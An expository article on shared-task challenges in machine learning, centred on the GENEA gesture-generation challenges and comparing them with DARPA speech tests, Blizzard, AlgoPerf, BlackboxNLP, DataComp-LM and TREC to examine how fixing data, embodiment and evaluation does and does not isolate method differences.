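# Shared-Task Challenges in Machine Learning: Comparing Systems on the Same Data, Body and Evaluation

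## What a shared-task challenge is and why fields run them

A shared-task challenge is a time-limited comparison in which several teams build systems for one task under common rules and the organisers evaluate all the outputs together. Speech researchers have worked this way since the 1980s, and the practice has spread to machine translation, information retrieval, computer vision and robotics. Fields run these challenges because research groups tend to choose their own data and evaluation methods, so when two papers report different scores, the difference may come largely from those choices rather than from the systems.

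This problem is severe in gesture generation, the automatic animation of a speaking character's hands and body. *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (Nagy, Voss and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 26 models published between 2023 and 2025 at leading computer-vision and graphics conferences. Researchers had directly compared only 19 of the 325 possible pairs, less than 6%, and ten of those comparisons involved a weak system released with a dataset. For about three-quarters of all possible pairs, the two models had not even been tested against the same third system.

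Results from separate papers are hard to compare partly because the models use different datasets. The two most popular, BEAT and BEAT2, were each used for only seven of the 26 models, and moving a model from one dataset to another takes work. The characters on screen differ too. Some papers showed raters a stick figure, some an untextured mesh, and most a 3D character that no other paper used. Papers also report raters' judgments in units that can't be compared directly. The DiffuseStyleGesture paper reported that raters scored its output about 4.1 out of 5 for fit to the speech, while the RAG-Gesture paper reported that raters preferred its output to a human recording 44.6% of the time.

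Nagy and colleagues then tested six published models side by side. Four came close to recorded human motion, with projected win rates of 41–46% against the recordings, while DiffuseStyleGesture and AMUSE did far worse. Readers could not have predicted this gap from the original papers, which had presented all six models as close to recorded motion. Nagy and colleagues leave open whether those claims were too generous or whether the two models did worse because they were moved to a new dataset.

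### Speech in, motion out

The GENEA (Generation and Evaluation of Non-verbal Behaviour for Embodied Agents) Challenge is a series of shared tests of gesture-generation systems, held in 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2026. Kucherenko, Jonell and colleagues, who organised the first, define the task in *A Large, Crowdsourced Evaluation of Gesture Generation Systems on Common Data* (2021). A system receives speech *s*, as audio, a transcript or both, and must produce a sequence of body poses *ĝ* that a person might plausibly go through while saying those words. In 2020 a pose consisted of the rotations of 15 upper-body joints, and systems had to produce 20 poses a second. One system represented each rotation as a 3×3 matrix, which comes to 135 numbers per pose and 2,700 per second of speech.

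Gesture generation has no single correct output. Someone who tells the same story twice will move differently the second time, and both performances can look natural. Speech recognition is easier to mark, because a program can count the errors against a human transcript. Even there, Geoffrois (2005) points out in *Speech recognition evaluation*, transcribers disagree on a few percent of the material. For gestures, automatic measures can be badly wrong. Kucherenko and colleagues computed the average jerk of each system's motion (the rate at which its acceleration changes), a common measure of smoothness. The system whose jerk came closest to that of the human recordings also got the lowest marks for looking human, with a median of 38 out of 100, against 72 for the recordings. So the organisers hire raters to watch and judge the clips.

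### Teams, entries and conditions

A team is a group that builds a system for the challenge, and its entry is the system, or the set of outputs, that it submits. Organisers add one or more baselines, which are already published systems that they run for comparison, and a human reference, which is recorded human behaviour that marks a high level of performance. Raters see these alongside the entries. Any source of outputs in the evaluation is called a condition, and GENEA 2020 had nine of them.

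| Label | Where the motion came from | Role |
|---|---|---|
| N | An actor's recorded motion, shown with the speech it belonged to | Human reference |
| M | The same actor's recorded motion, shown with speech from another moment | Human reference for motion quality; a low mark for fit to the speech |
| BA | A published system that uses only the audio | Baseline |
| BT | A published system that uses only the transcript | Baseline |
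| SA to SE | Five teams' systems | Entries |

The extra conditions give readers something to compare the entries' scores with. In 2020, the best entry had a median human-likeness rating of 60, while the better baseline got 55 and the recorded actor 72. The best entry was therefore modestly better than the older systems but still well short of a person.

How informative the lower mark is depends on which baselines the organisers choose, and in 2020 they had little to guide them because nobody had yet established which published system was best. Kucherenko and colleagues chose two recent systems that had public code and were easy to reproduce, a choice they describe as partly subjective. The systems' original developers then adapted them to the challenge data. The organisers also re-implemented a third, better-known kind of system but dropped it when the results were poor. They could not tell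 whether the dataset was too small for the method or their own tuning was at fault.

### GENEA 2020 from call to publication

The challenge began as an addition to a new academic workshop. The workshop's call for papers (GENEA, 2020) mentioned the challenge in one sentence, with a separate call for teams to follow.

On 1 July the organisers released the training data, which consisted of 3 hours and 40 minutes of speech audio, motion and corrected transcripts from one male actor talking freely. Teams also received the code for both baselines and access to a server that turned motion files into videos of the challenge's avatar. These videos matched the ones raters would later see, except for their lower resolution, so teams could check how their motion would look to raters before submitting it.

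On 7 August the organisers released 20 minutes of test speech without the actor's motion, and teams had until 15 August to return motion for all of it. Eight days is plenty of time to run a finished system but leaves little time to build a new one around the test material. The organisers had picked 40 segments of about ten seconds each for the raters to watch, and they kept the choice secret so that teams could not polish those clips and neglect the rest. The rules in the workshop slides of GENEA (2020) allowed one submission per team, limited outside data, banned post-processing and required teams to present their work. Of the sixteen teams that signed up, five submitted entries.

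Kucherenko and colleagues then ran two online rating studies and analysed the answers of 125 raters in each. In one study, raters watched silent clips and scored how human-like the motion looked. In the other, they also heard the speech and scored how appropriate the gestures were for it. Each page showed clips from most of the conditions side by side, all for the same stretch of speech, and raters scored each clip on a slider from 0 to 100. The two studies yielded 18,000 ratings. At the advertised rates of £5.75 and £6.50 per rater, paying the raters whose answers were analysed cost a little over £1,500. That is a modest sum for comparing nine conditions, but Kucherenko and colleagues observe that single papers often recruit too few raters to separate the systems they test, and few authors would spend their own budget on rating other people's systems.

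Papers for the workshop were due on 12 September. The organisers' first report, *The GENEA Challenge 2020* (2020), appeared on 16 October, two days before the workshop. Yoon (2020) announced the workshop as an online event in *Invitation to attend the GENEA Workshop at the IVA 2020*. The first results came three and a half months after the data release, and the full conference paper followed in April 2021.

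The fourth challenge kept nearly the same schedule. Under the call for participation, *GENEA Challenge @ ECCV 2026* (Yoon, 2026), teams would get the test inputs on 21 June, return their motion by 28 June, see the results on 10 July and present in September.

### "Not a contest"

Kucherenko and colleagues write that their challenge aims to compare approaches and to measure how far synthetic gestures are from natural ones. They insist that it "is not a contest, nor a competition", and several practical choices follow from this.

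A prize contest needs one score per entry to decide who gets the prize. GENEA 2020 did not need a single winner, and its organisers published separate rankings for human-likeness and appropriateness. Some entries did better on one and worse on the other, so readers can learn more from the two rankings than from an average about which approaches produce natural movement and which follow the speech.

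Documentation also matters more when the purpose is to learn which methods work. A sponsor awarding a prize may be content with a working system, but researchers can learn almost nothing from a score without a description of the method. GENEA therefore requires teams to provide a description in order to take part. By 2026, teams could submit a full paper, a four-page technical report or, for systems already described in print, a one-page account of what they had changed for the challenge.

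The third consequence is anonymity, which is also the least secure. The 2021 paper labels the entries with letters and does not list which team had which, though teams were free to reveal their own. Geoffrois, then at the French defence procurement agency, considered named results the only scientifically acceptable option, but granted that companies have money at stake and that outsiders may misread a ranking. He added that readers can usually work out which team is behind an anonymous result anyway. The GENEA organisers' workshop slides include a key matching letters to teams.

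Organisers also cannot stop anyone from using the published medians to make a ranking. The disclaimer covers what organisers reward and what they ask teams to hand over, but they cannot control how a team uses a good result in its next grant application.

A challenge is easy to confuse with a static benchmark, in which someone publishes a dataset and a scoring method, and researchers run their own systems and report their own scores. A static benchmark costs little to run, is always open, and suits tasks that a program can score. Its weakness is that the test material stays the same while everyone studies it. Geoffrois compares evaluating learning systems to examining students, who need a new paper for each exam, and contrasts it with benchmarking cars, which can use the same track every year. In a challenge, the organisers test systems on material that is new, or at least that the teams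 have not yet seen, and score the results themselves.

A living leaderboard accepts new systems continuously and repeats its evaluation as they arrive. *Towards a GENEA Leaderboard* (2024) announced one for gesture generation, which GENEA describes as a cross between its own challenges and services such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models. The leaderboard's first benchmark was the six-model test by Nagy and colleagues, with 16,000 votes. By the time of the supplement to *Towards Reliable Human Evaluations in Gesture Generation* (2026), they had added a seventh model and collected more votes on the first six, bringing the total to 20,000. A challenge cannot grow in this way because it covers only the systems entered that year.

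That limit has had consequences. The GENEA Challenges began in 2020 to make gesture systems comparable, and the count of 19 out of 325 covers papers published three to five years later. Nagy and colleagues describe the challenge results as isolated user studies and leave open whether the series has solved the problem of missing standards. Their survey suggests that it had not done so outside the challenges, because none of the 26 papers had adopted the later challenges' method for testing whether motion fits the speech. The organisers now run the two formats together, and entries to the 2026 challenge also go onto the leaderboard.

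### From speech recognition to gestures

Speech recognition was the first field to have trouble comparing its systems. Geoffrois recounts that in the 1970s, groups working for ARPA, the American military research agency later renamed DARPA, measured their systems on the same task but on different databases. In the early 1980s a NATO research group produced a common database, but researchers had no strong incentive to use it. Shared data alone was evidently not enough, and someone also had to set a date and collect the results.

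DARPA did so with the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set out the rules for an early round. Two sites, Carnegie Mellon University and the contractor BBN, received training recordings from one shared corpus. They received the test recordings in the last week of February and had to report results on 100 specified sentences at a meeting in March. The plan had been to use 1,200 sentences, but processing them would have taken the computers too long. The rules also specified how to write the output, with "Hong-Kong" as one word and "Bering Strait" as two, because otherwise two sites' systems could recognize the same words but be scored with different numbers of errors.

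The controls were loose by later standards. Each site could use its own scoring software. Both sites already had the full list of sentences from which the test was drawn, and in some cases they had fitted their grammars to it. Pallett barred the sites from tuning on the test recordings, but he allowed so many exceptions for experiments that, as he acknowledged, the material would be of limited use for future tests. In a live part of the evaluation, visitors read sentences aloud to the machines, which got through three to five sentences in half an hour.

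Mark Liberman, a linguist who directs the Linguistic Data Consortium, has given the best-known account of why shared tasks lasted. Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, defines a "common task" as an open competition in which researchers compare approaches using shared training data and a formal evaluation metric. He credits the method with three decades of steadily improving technology. He says its original purpose was to guard against fraud, since a funder who sets the test does not have to take a contractor's word for the result. It also improved communication more than expected. Groups working on the same problem with the same metric can quickly tell whether another group's idea is worth copying, and newcomers who have the data can start without building everything from scratch.

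There is little hard evidence for this, despite the enthusiasm. Geoffrois offers one suggestive case, a French campaign on transcribing broadcasts, to which teams submitted eight systems when only one had existed before. Nobody knows how many of the eight would have appeared without the campaign, but such a large increase in a small national field is at least what we would expect from Liberman's account.

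Speech synthesis adopted the format late and faced a difficulty that gesture generation would later share, because no error rate can measure how pleasant a voice sounds. Black and Tokuda (2005), in *The Blizzard Challenge*, envied the speech recognition community's metric and central funding. Synthetic voices had taken many person-years to build, and developers had tuned each system to its own recordings, so it was hard to tell whether a voice sounded good because of the technique or the speaker. Black and Tokuda released two single-speaker databases of about 1,200 sentences each in advance. On 15 January 2005 they released two more, together with 250 test sentences, and gave teams a week, later extended to two, to build the new voices and return the audio. They had no safeguard against tuning to the test sentences and trusted the teams not to do it. Bennett (2005), in *Large scale evaluation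 of corpus-based synthesizers*, calls the challenge the first evaluation to compare voices that different systems had built from the same data.

Six teams took part. Black and Tokuda added a seventh, "Team Studio", the original speakers reading the 250 sentences, to find out how far the machines were from natural speech. They published the results under letters so that teams could remain anonymous. One company had hesitated to take part because it feared that publication might harm it.

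Blizzard became an annual event, and Ling and King (2020) invited teams to the sixteenth in *The Blizzard Challenge 2020*. That same year, the GENEA organisers adopted its lettered entries, its use of long test material from which they cut a few clips, and most of its statistical analysis. Blizzard had used both online and laboratory listeners, but GENEA recruited all its raters online because Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues had found no significant difference between the two groups in an earlier experiment.

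## The claim that only the method differs

The case for shared-task challenges rests on a short argument. A system's score depends on the method its builders used, the data it learned from, the embodiment that shows its output, the evaluation protocol, and anything else that happens to matter:

score = *f*(method, data, embodiment, evaluation, other factors)

The organisers keep the data, body and evaluation the same for every entry. If everything else except the method is also the same, or doesn't affect the scores, any difference between two entries' scores must come from their methods.

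Kucherenko and colleagues (2021) conclude that differences in outcome are "solely attributable to differences between the motion-generation methods". In *Evaluating gesture generation in a large-scale open challenge*, Kucherenko, Wolfert and colleagues (2023) claim to have controlled every source of variation in GENEA 2022 "except the system-building itself". The later claim is weaker because building a system involves much more than choosing a method.

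The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and most of them are easy to check. The organisers publish the data, and they render and evaluate all the motion themselves. The premise about other factors is harder to check because it covers everything a team does between receiving the data and returning its motion.

### Person-hours and data cleaning

After the 2022 challenge, the organisers collected figures on how long teams had worked on their entries. Some had spent 40 to 60 person-hours, and two had spent 800 or more. Those two reported spending much of the time preparing the data, which the other teams did not. For example, they cut the recordings into short segments and labelled them for motion quality. The rules allowed teams to annotate the data, clean it or leave parts of it out, but not to add motion data from elsewhere.

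One of the two teams, GestureMaster, came first for human-likeness. Its system stitches together snippets of recorded motion, and the team chose by hand which recordings the system could use. In the full-body part of the challenge, its entry got a median rating of 71, compared with 70 for the human reference and no more than 53 for any other entry. Kucherenko and colleagues attribute the narrow win over real human motion partly to this selection. Motion capture makes errors, particularly with fingers, and a team can drop bad recordings from its training data, but some of the errors remained in the human reference.

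Kucherenko and colleagues conclude that time spent on data preparation is probably worthwhile, and note that leading teams in the Blizzard Challenges also did a lot of manual work on their data. One successful team is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is enough to show that the other factors were not equal, since the hours varied more than tenfold and some of them went into work that plausibly raised the score.

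GestureMaster was also the only team known to have stitched recorded clips together. The other teams that described their systems generated poses with neural networks. Nobody can tell from the scores how much of GestureMaster's 18-point lead over the next entry came from stitching and how much from careful selection. The two effects may not be separable, because a system that replays recordings also replays their faults.

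Unequal effort can also make an unimportant design choice look important. In 2022, systems that represented joint rotations as matrices tended to look more human than those that used exponential maps, a more compact format. The organisers' baseline code used exponential maps. Kucherenko and colleagues point out that teams with little time were more likely to keep that format, so the pattern might only reflect how long each team had worked.

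### The same algorithm, entered twice

Suppose two teams enter the same neural network architecture. One trains it for a week on the recordings as supplied, while the other spends five months removing bad recordings and adjusting settings, and scores 15 points higher. The claim that their methods must differ is true only if "method" means everything each team did rather than just the architecture, and in that case a reader can learn very little about the architecture from the scores.

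Something close to this has happened in AlgoPerf, a competition between training algorithms, the procedures that adjust a neural network's parameters as it learns. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first round, which drew 18 entries from ten teams. Each entry trained the same eight networks on the same tasks and hardware, and the organisers measured how long it took to reach a set level of performance. Teams could not change the networks and could supply only four pieces of code, which controlled how the algorithm updates the parameters, what it keeps track of, which examples it sees and how many it processes at once.

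The organisers also fixed the budget for tuning, the search for good settings such as the learning rate. Under one set of rules, each team submitted a range of settings, and the organisers tried five combinations from it and counted the fastest. Under the other, the algorithm received no outside tuning, and any time it spent trying out settings counted as training time. Distributed Shampoo won under the first rules, training networks about 28% faster on average than the baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW won under the second with a gain of about 8% and was the only entry there to beat the baseline.

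Differences between software frameworks were hard to remove, though they had nothing to do with the algorithms. Teams could write their entries in JAX or PyTorch, which by default give a network different random starting values and sometimes compute the same function in slightly different ways. The organisers had to rewrite parts of the tasks until both frameworks did the same calculations. Early on, the speed gap between them could reach 60%. After considerable engineering, most of the differences were within 12%.

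The gap came back in the second round. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 entries on newer hardware, under the rules that don't allow outside tuning. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first in its PyTorch version and fifth in its JAX version, although the two shared their core settings. On one speech recognition task, each training step took more than five times as long in JAX, partly because the organisers had switched off a faster routine that calculated gradients incorrectly. On an image task, PyTorch took more than twice as long, and the organisers are still looking for the reason.

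The Muon algorithm came sixth in PyTorch and tenth in JAX. To explain the difference, Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one thing at a time and calculated what each version would have scored. A score of 1 means that an entry was the fastest on every task.

| Framework | How the GPUs divide Muon's main calculation | Settings taken from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAX | Each repeats all of it | JAX entry | 0.285 |
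| PyTorch | Each repeats all of it | JAX entry | 0.297 |
| PyTorch | Each does a share | JAX entry | 0.314 |
| PyTorch | Each does a share | PyTorch entry | 0.423 |
| PyTorch | Each repeats all of it | PyTorch entry | 0.383 |

The first and fourth rows are the actual entries. Almost four-fifths of the gap between them comes from the settings, and the rest from the framework and the more efficient code. A reader could not have known this from the ranking alone.

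The name of an entry can mislead too. Two entries were called AdEMAMix, after an algorithm that adds a long-term memory of past gradients to the widely used AdamW and phases it in gradually. The entry that came second phased the memory in over 500,000 steps, but the training runs were only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps long, so the memory had little effect. Kasimbeg and colleagues describe this entry as a well-tuned AdamW. The entry that did use the memory came twelfth.

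Luck is another factor besides the method. Networks start from random values, so the same algorithm can succeed on one run and fail on the next. In the first round, the organisers ran each test five times and used the median. On one image task, two entries and the baseline reached the target at least once but fell just short on most attempts. With a single run each, chance would have decided whether they got any credit. Each GENEA team submits one set of motion, so the organisers cannot take a median over repeated runs.

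### Whether effort belongs to the method

One answer is that tuning and data cleaning are part of the method, because a system does not work without them. In their 2025 report, Kasimbeg and colleagues argue that researchers who publish an algorithm and leave users to find the settings have not finished specifying it, and that a comparison "can only directly measure the behavior of specific implementations". Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, had already warned in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) that a valid entry might require people who invent training algorithms to think more about tuning than they were used to. The same reasoning applies to GestureMaster, because a company that wants natural-looking gestures can use the system together with the hand-picked clips and has no reason to care which of the two makes the gestures look natural.

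The opposite answer is that effort is a resource, like money or computers, and that a comparison of methods should hold it equal. A researcher choosing between clip stitching and neural networks wants to know which is better for the same amount of work. Data cleaning carries over from one method to another, so any of the other teams could have trained on GestureMaster's selection, and some might have gained as much from it. Someone who uses the 2022 ranking to judge clip stitching therefore risks crediting the technique with gains that came from several months of labour.

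Organisers who accept the second answer have few good ways to act on it. They could cap teams' hours, but they would have to trust teams to report them honestly. They could publish one cleaned dataset and forbid further cleaning, but then they would learn nothing about cleaning. AlgoPerf's five trials equalise only the tuning done during scoring, so a team with more staff can still spend longer choosing the range of settings it submits.

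The challenge design supports the first reading, that one entry, with all the work that went into it, did better than another under the same conditions. On that reading, "solely attributable" is nearly true, apart from luck, but only if "method" includes staffing and patience. The 2022 phrase about system-building is more accurate. Claims about a particular technique need further evidence, such as the step-by-step comparison of the two Muon entries.

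### Confounds and interactions

Even if teams put in equal effort, holding a factor fixed removes confounding but not interactions. A factor is a confound when it differs between the systems and also affects their scores. An interaction is present when the size of one system's advantage over another depends on the factor's value, so a result obtained at one value may not hold at others.

An invented example shows the difference. System A works well with little data but is sensitive to faulty recordings. System B needs a lot of data and tolerates faults. One dataset is small and clean, and the other is large and noisy. Raters would score the four combinations like this:

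| | Small, clean dataset | Large, noisy dataset |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 62 | 50 |
| System B | 54 | 58 |

Suppose A's developers publish a score of 62 on the small dataset and B's developers publish a score of 58 on the large one. The 4-point difference combines two effects, so readers can't take it as A's advantage over B. A is 8 points better than B on the small dataset, but B scores 4 points more on the large dataset than it would on the small one, which reduces the difference to 4. A challenge removes the second effect by having both systems use the same data.

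Which system is better depends on the dataset. A wins by 8 points if the organisers choose the small one, and B wins by 8 points if they choose the large one. Both challenges would be fair, and hiring more raters would not bring their results closer together. Averaged over the two datasets, the systems tie at 56.

Real rankings reverse in this way too. The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task compared methods for finding out how language models work inside. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes ten methods from four teams. In the main track, a method had to find a "circuit", a small set of a model's internal components responsible for a particular ability, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a circuit, the organisers replaced the activity of everything outside it with activity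 from a different input, and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right answer.

Two of the methods swapped places when the model changed. One, called IPE, traces whole paths through the model. The other, from a different team, drops connections whose effects are inconsistent and picks the best combination of those that remain. These are their scores on the sentence-completion task, where higher is better:

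| | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| IPE | 2.24 | 0.35 |
| Consistent connections | 1.89 | 1.71 |

If the organisers had tested only GPT-2 Small, they would have ranked IPE ahead. The ranking also depended on the measure, so Arad and colleagues name no overall winner. A method that combines several others was strongest when the score measured how well circuits did the task, while the method based on consistent connections was especially strong when the score measured how closely circuits matched the full model's behaviour.

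In AlgoPerf's second round, an entry that narrowly missed the target on a task got no credit for that task, so Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated the ranking with every target 10% easier. In a similar reversal, the genuine AdEMAMix entry rose from twelfth place to second, and the winner fell to third. The Muon comparison shows a smaller interaction, in which dividing the calculation among the GPUs added 0.017 to the score with the JAX entry's settings and 0.040 with the PyTorch entry's.

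Interactions are sometimes too small to matter. In AlgoPerf's first round, the organisers recalculated the results with each task left out in turn, and the winners changed in only one case. Organisers have to test how far a result carries over.

Interactions also complicate comparisons between years. GENEA 2022 used the same two baselines as GENEA 2020, adapted to a new dataset with several speakers, finger motion and full conversations. In 2020 the better baseline was within 5 points of the best entry for human-likeness. In the upper-body part of the 2022 challenge it was 33 points behind, scoring 36 against 69. Kucherenko and colleagues see the wider gap as a sign that the field is improving. That may well be right, but the baselines may also have suited the new data less well, and this comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

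### What organisers fix decides what they compare

GENEA fixes the data and lets the systems vary, but this is a choice, and other organisers have made it differently.

| | Held fixed | Left to the teams |
|---|---|---|
| GENEA | Motion dataset, avatar, rating studies | The gesture-generation system |
| AlgoPerf | Networks, tasks, hardware, tuning budget | The training algorithm |
| DataComp-LM | Network design, training recipe, test tasks | The training data |
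| BlackboxNLP 2025 | Language models, tasks, measures | The method of analysis |

DataComp-LM roughly reverses GENEA's setup by comparing datasets for training language models, instead of comparing systems trained on the same data. It is a standing benchmark with no deadline. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built it because earlier researchers had tested their new datasets on models with different designs, settings and amounts of computing power. When one dataset appeared to beat another, the model trained on it might have been better.

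Teams start from 240 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text collected from the web. They can filter this text or, in a separate track, mix in other sources. They then train a model on the result using standard code and fixed settings, and test it on 53 tasks. Teams therefore compete on data cleaning, the same step that makes GENEA's ranking harder to interpret. In 416 experiments of their own, Li and colleagues found that changing details of the program that selects good documents could raise a model's accuracy on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, from 35% to 44%. This shows that the choice of data can produce large differences when the rest of the system stays the same. It doesn't prove that cleaning explains GestureMaster's lead, since text and motion are very different.

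Li and colleagues also looked for an interaction between dataset and model size. Training a large model is expensive, so they let teams work at five scales, but a dataset that helps a small model might not help a large one. They compared ten ways of preparing data on models with about 7 billion parameters and on smaller ones. Scores at the smallest scale, about 400 million parameters, had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 7 billion, and scores at the two scales in between had correlations of 0.96 and 0.98 with them. Small experiments were therefore a good guide to larger ones, at least up to 7 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of current commercial models.

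In the BlackboxNLP task, teams enter tools for studying a fixed set of language models, whereas most language-model challenges compare the models themselves. The organisers took the tasks and measures from *MIB*, a benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) had introduced that year. Holding the models constant let Mueller and colleagues show that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's activity into interpretable features, did no better at locating concepts than the model's raw neurons. Resources still varied between teams. Many entries lack results for the larger models, and Arad and colleagues suggest that some teams may have run short of memory or GPU access before the deadline.

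### Isolating one component

Organisers can also fix part of a system and let the rest vary. NIST, which had helped DARPA run its speech recognition tests, did this in the late 1990s at its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), in a task on searching radio and television news. Each system combined a speech recogniser, which turned the recordings into text, with a search engine, which looked through the text. Either part could cause a poor result, so NIST's *SDR Evaluation Approach* lists control conditions among the things the organisers provide, along with the recordings and queries.

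*The TREC Spoken Document Retrieval Track* (Garofolo, Auzanne and Voorhees) describes three main conditions. In the Reference condition, teams searched transcripts made by people. In the Baseline condition, they searched the same machine-made transcripts, which contained errors. In the Speech condition, they started from the recordings and used their own speech recogniser or a partner's. The first two conditions compare search engines, and the third compares whole systems.

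In 1997 each query had one correct story, and the University of Massachusetts had the best system in all three conditions. It ranked the correct story first for 79% of queries with the human transcripts, 64% with the shared machine transcripts and 77% with transcripts from its partner's recogniser. About half the words in the shared machine transcripts were wrong. If the team used the same search engine throughout, the poor transcripts lowered its score by 15 percentage points, and a better recogniser recovered 13 of them.

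By 1999 the same team no longer led in every condition. AT&T had the best search results on both the human transcripts and the shared machine transcripts, but Cambridge University came first in the Speech condition, where teams used their own recognisers. Cambridge also had the most accurate recogniser, with 20.5% of words wrong, compared with 27.5% for the shared machine transcripts. If the challenge had included only the Speech condition, Cambridge would have ranked first and readers could not have told whether its search engine was the reason. AT&T's better results in the other two conditions suggest that it was not.

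A control condition works only if the rest of the system stays the same. In 1998 one of AT&T's runs on machine transcripts beat its run on human transcripts. The team had added related words from newspaper articles to the machine transcripts but not to the human ones, so the two runs differed in search method as well as in transcript quality. NIST had a similar problem with a condition in which systems were not told where each news story began and ended. Scores fell, but those systems also had to search through commercials and filler that NIST had removed for the others. Garofolo and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

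NIST also offered a condition that made it possible to measure an interaction between search engine and transcript quality. Teams submitted their recognisers' transcripts, NIST shared them, and four teams ran their search engines on everyone's. This extends the invented table of two systems and two datasets to four search engines and nine sets of transcripts in 1999. Without an interaction, every engine's score would fall by the same amount as recognition errors increased. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score of LIMSI's engine fell by about 0.033 for every ten percentage points of extra errors, and that of AT&T's fell by about 0.008. The average fall was 0.016, small enough for Garofolo and colleagues to call spoken-news search robust to recognition errors.

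GENEA 2022 had nothing comparable, because teams submitted finished motion. An equivalent test would have required several teams to retrain their systems on GestureMaster's hand-picked recordings. If the other systems had then matched GestureMaster, the cleaner data would have explained its lead. If they had not, the case for clip stitching would be much stronger.

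## Fixing the training data and hiding the test data

To give every team the same data, the organisers choose the recordings, throw out faulty ones, transcribe the speech and convert everything to one format. They then set part of the material aside for testing and write rules about what else teams may use. Any of these decisions can help some systems more than others. Two teams that receive the same files can still train on different material.

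### What the GENEA teams received

GENEA's data grew from one man's monologues in 2020 to two-sided conversations in 2023.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | One actor, alone | Several pairs in conversation, one side at a time | Pairs in conversation, both sides |
| Motion | Upper body, no fingers | Full body with fingers | Full body with fingers |
| What a system may respond to | Audio and transcript | The same, plus a label for the speaker | The same, plus the partner's speech and motion |
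| Training data | 3 h 40 min | 18 h | The 2022 training and validation data |
| Validation data | None | 40 min | The 2022 test data |
| Test data | 20 min | 40 min | 41 new excerpts of about a minute, plus 29 for one of the studies |

For the 2020 challenge, Kucherenko and colleagues used recordings from the Trinity Gesture Dataset. They left out the fingers because the motion capture had recorded them poorly. They transcribed the speech with Google's speech recogniser, corrected the result by hand and replaced the names of real people with placeholders. The data had only one speaker, so a system could do well by learning his habits.

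For 2022 the organisers switched to Talking With Hands, a dataset with 50 hours of conversations between pairs of people. Kucherenko and colleagues removed 46 of its 116 takes because the audio was missing or the motion capture was poor, especially for the fingers.

They also changed how the files described motion. The original files gave each joint's rotation relative to a contorted default pose. The organisers recalculated the rotations relative to a T-pose, a figure standing with its arms stretched out to the sides, so that most rotations would be close to zero and would not jump between 180 and −180 degrees. This substantially improved the output of the audio-only baseline. If every team had prepared the files itself, a good method might have lost to a worse one because of an awkward default pose. The change probably did not help all entries equally, since the way rotations are expressed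 matters less to a system that replays recorded clips than to a neural network that must predict them.

The 2022 systems had to animate one person without data on the conversation partner. Recordings of the partners were mostly in the dataset too, but the organisers did not link the two sides of a conversation, so a system could not learn to connect a nod with the partner's question that prompted it. *The GENEA Challenge 2023* (Kucherenko, Nagy and colleagues, 2023) supplied the partner's audio, transcript and motion as well. The organisers included each training conversation twice, swapping which speaker was to be animated and which was the partner. They had already published the 2022 test motion, so they reused it as validation data and built a new test set from recordings they had left out the year before.

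GENEA controls what data teams may learn from, but teams can choose to use only part of it. In 2022 the ReprGesture team trained on a single speaker because it worried that different people's styles would interfere with each other. The DeepMotion and Forgerons teams cut out passages in which the person was silent.

### Outside speech allowed, outside motion banned

Under the 2022 rules, teams could clean the supplied data, annotate it by hand, and add speech and text from other sources. They could also use models trained on outside speech or text, such as wav2vec for audio and BERT for text, but not outside motion data or any model already trained on motion.

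Kucherenko and colleagues explain that, without this ban, the results would probably depend on how much data each team could get. They say this had happened in many Blizzard Challenges and call it "not an interesting scientific conclusion to replicate".

The case against outside speech data is weaker than the case against outside motion data, although a team with a better speech model could still win for reasons unrelated to how it generates gestures. Anyone can download BERT, whereas recording motion takes a studio and performers, so other teams cannot match a team's own recordings in a few weeks. Outside speech also contains no examples of the motion that systems must generate, so a system with a pretrained speech model still has to learn how people move from the challenge data.

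The 2022 results do not suggest that outside speech models decided the ranking. Two teams processed the audio with large pretrained models, ReprGesture with WavLM and UEA Digital Humans with PASE+. They came sixth and fifth respectively of the ten teams in the organisers' list, which is ordered by median human-likeness. This is weak evidence because the entries differed in many other ways. It is even weaker evidence about appropriateness, where processing the speech well should matter more.

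The rule is harder to apply to a model trained on video. Such a model may never have processed a joint angle, but its training data includes many people gesturing while they talk. A team could use it to label the training data or suggest suitable gestures, and the organisers would have to decide whether the model counted as a motion model.

Organisers can also give every team extra motion data. In 2023 they adapted BEAT, one of the two most popular gesture datasets, to the challenge's skeleton and let teams choose whether to use it. No team did, so the challenge could not show whether more motion data would have helped.

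### Closed and open conditions

GENEA's rule mixes two older designs. In a closed condition, teams may train only on data the organisers specify, while in an open condition they may train on anything. A closed condition is better for comparing methods, but it cannot show how good a system could be with all available data.

Speech recognition researchers ran both in an ARPA-sponsored evaluation in November 1993, which Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues describe in *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation*. All eleven research groups had to take a central test, the "hub", in which systems transcribed sentences read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. Nine optional "spokes" tested particular problems, such as noisy rooms and unfamiliar microphones.

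Each group ran the hub test at least twice. In the open run, groups could use any training data. In the closed run, they could train on only about 62 hours of speech and had to use a language model supplied by the organisers. This model, the part of a recogniser that predicts which words are likely to follow each other, was built from about 35 million words of the same newspaper. With the language model and the amount of speech fixed, the closed run compared how well the systems recognised sounds. The open run showed the best performance the field could achieve at the time. A smaller version of the hub, for groups with less computing power, limited the closed run to 12 hours of speech.

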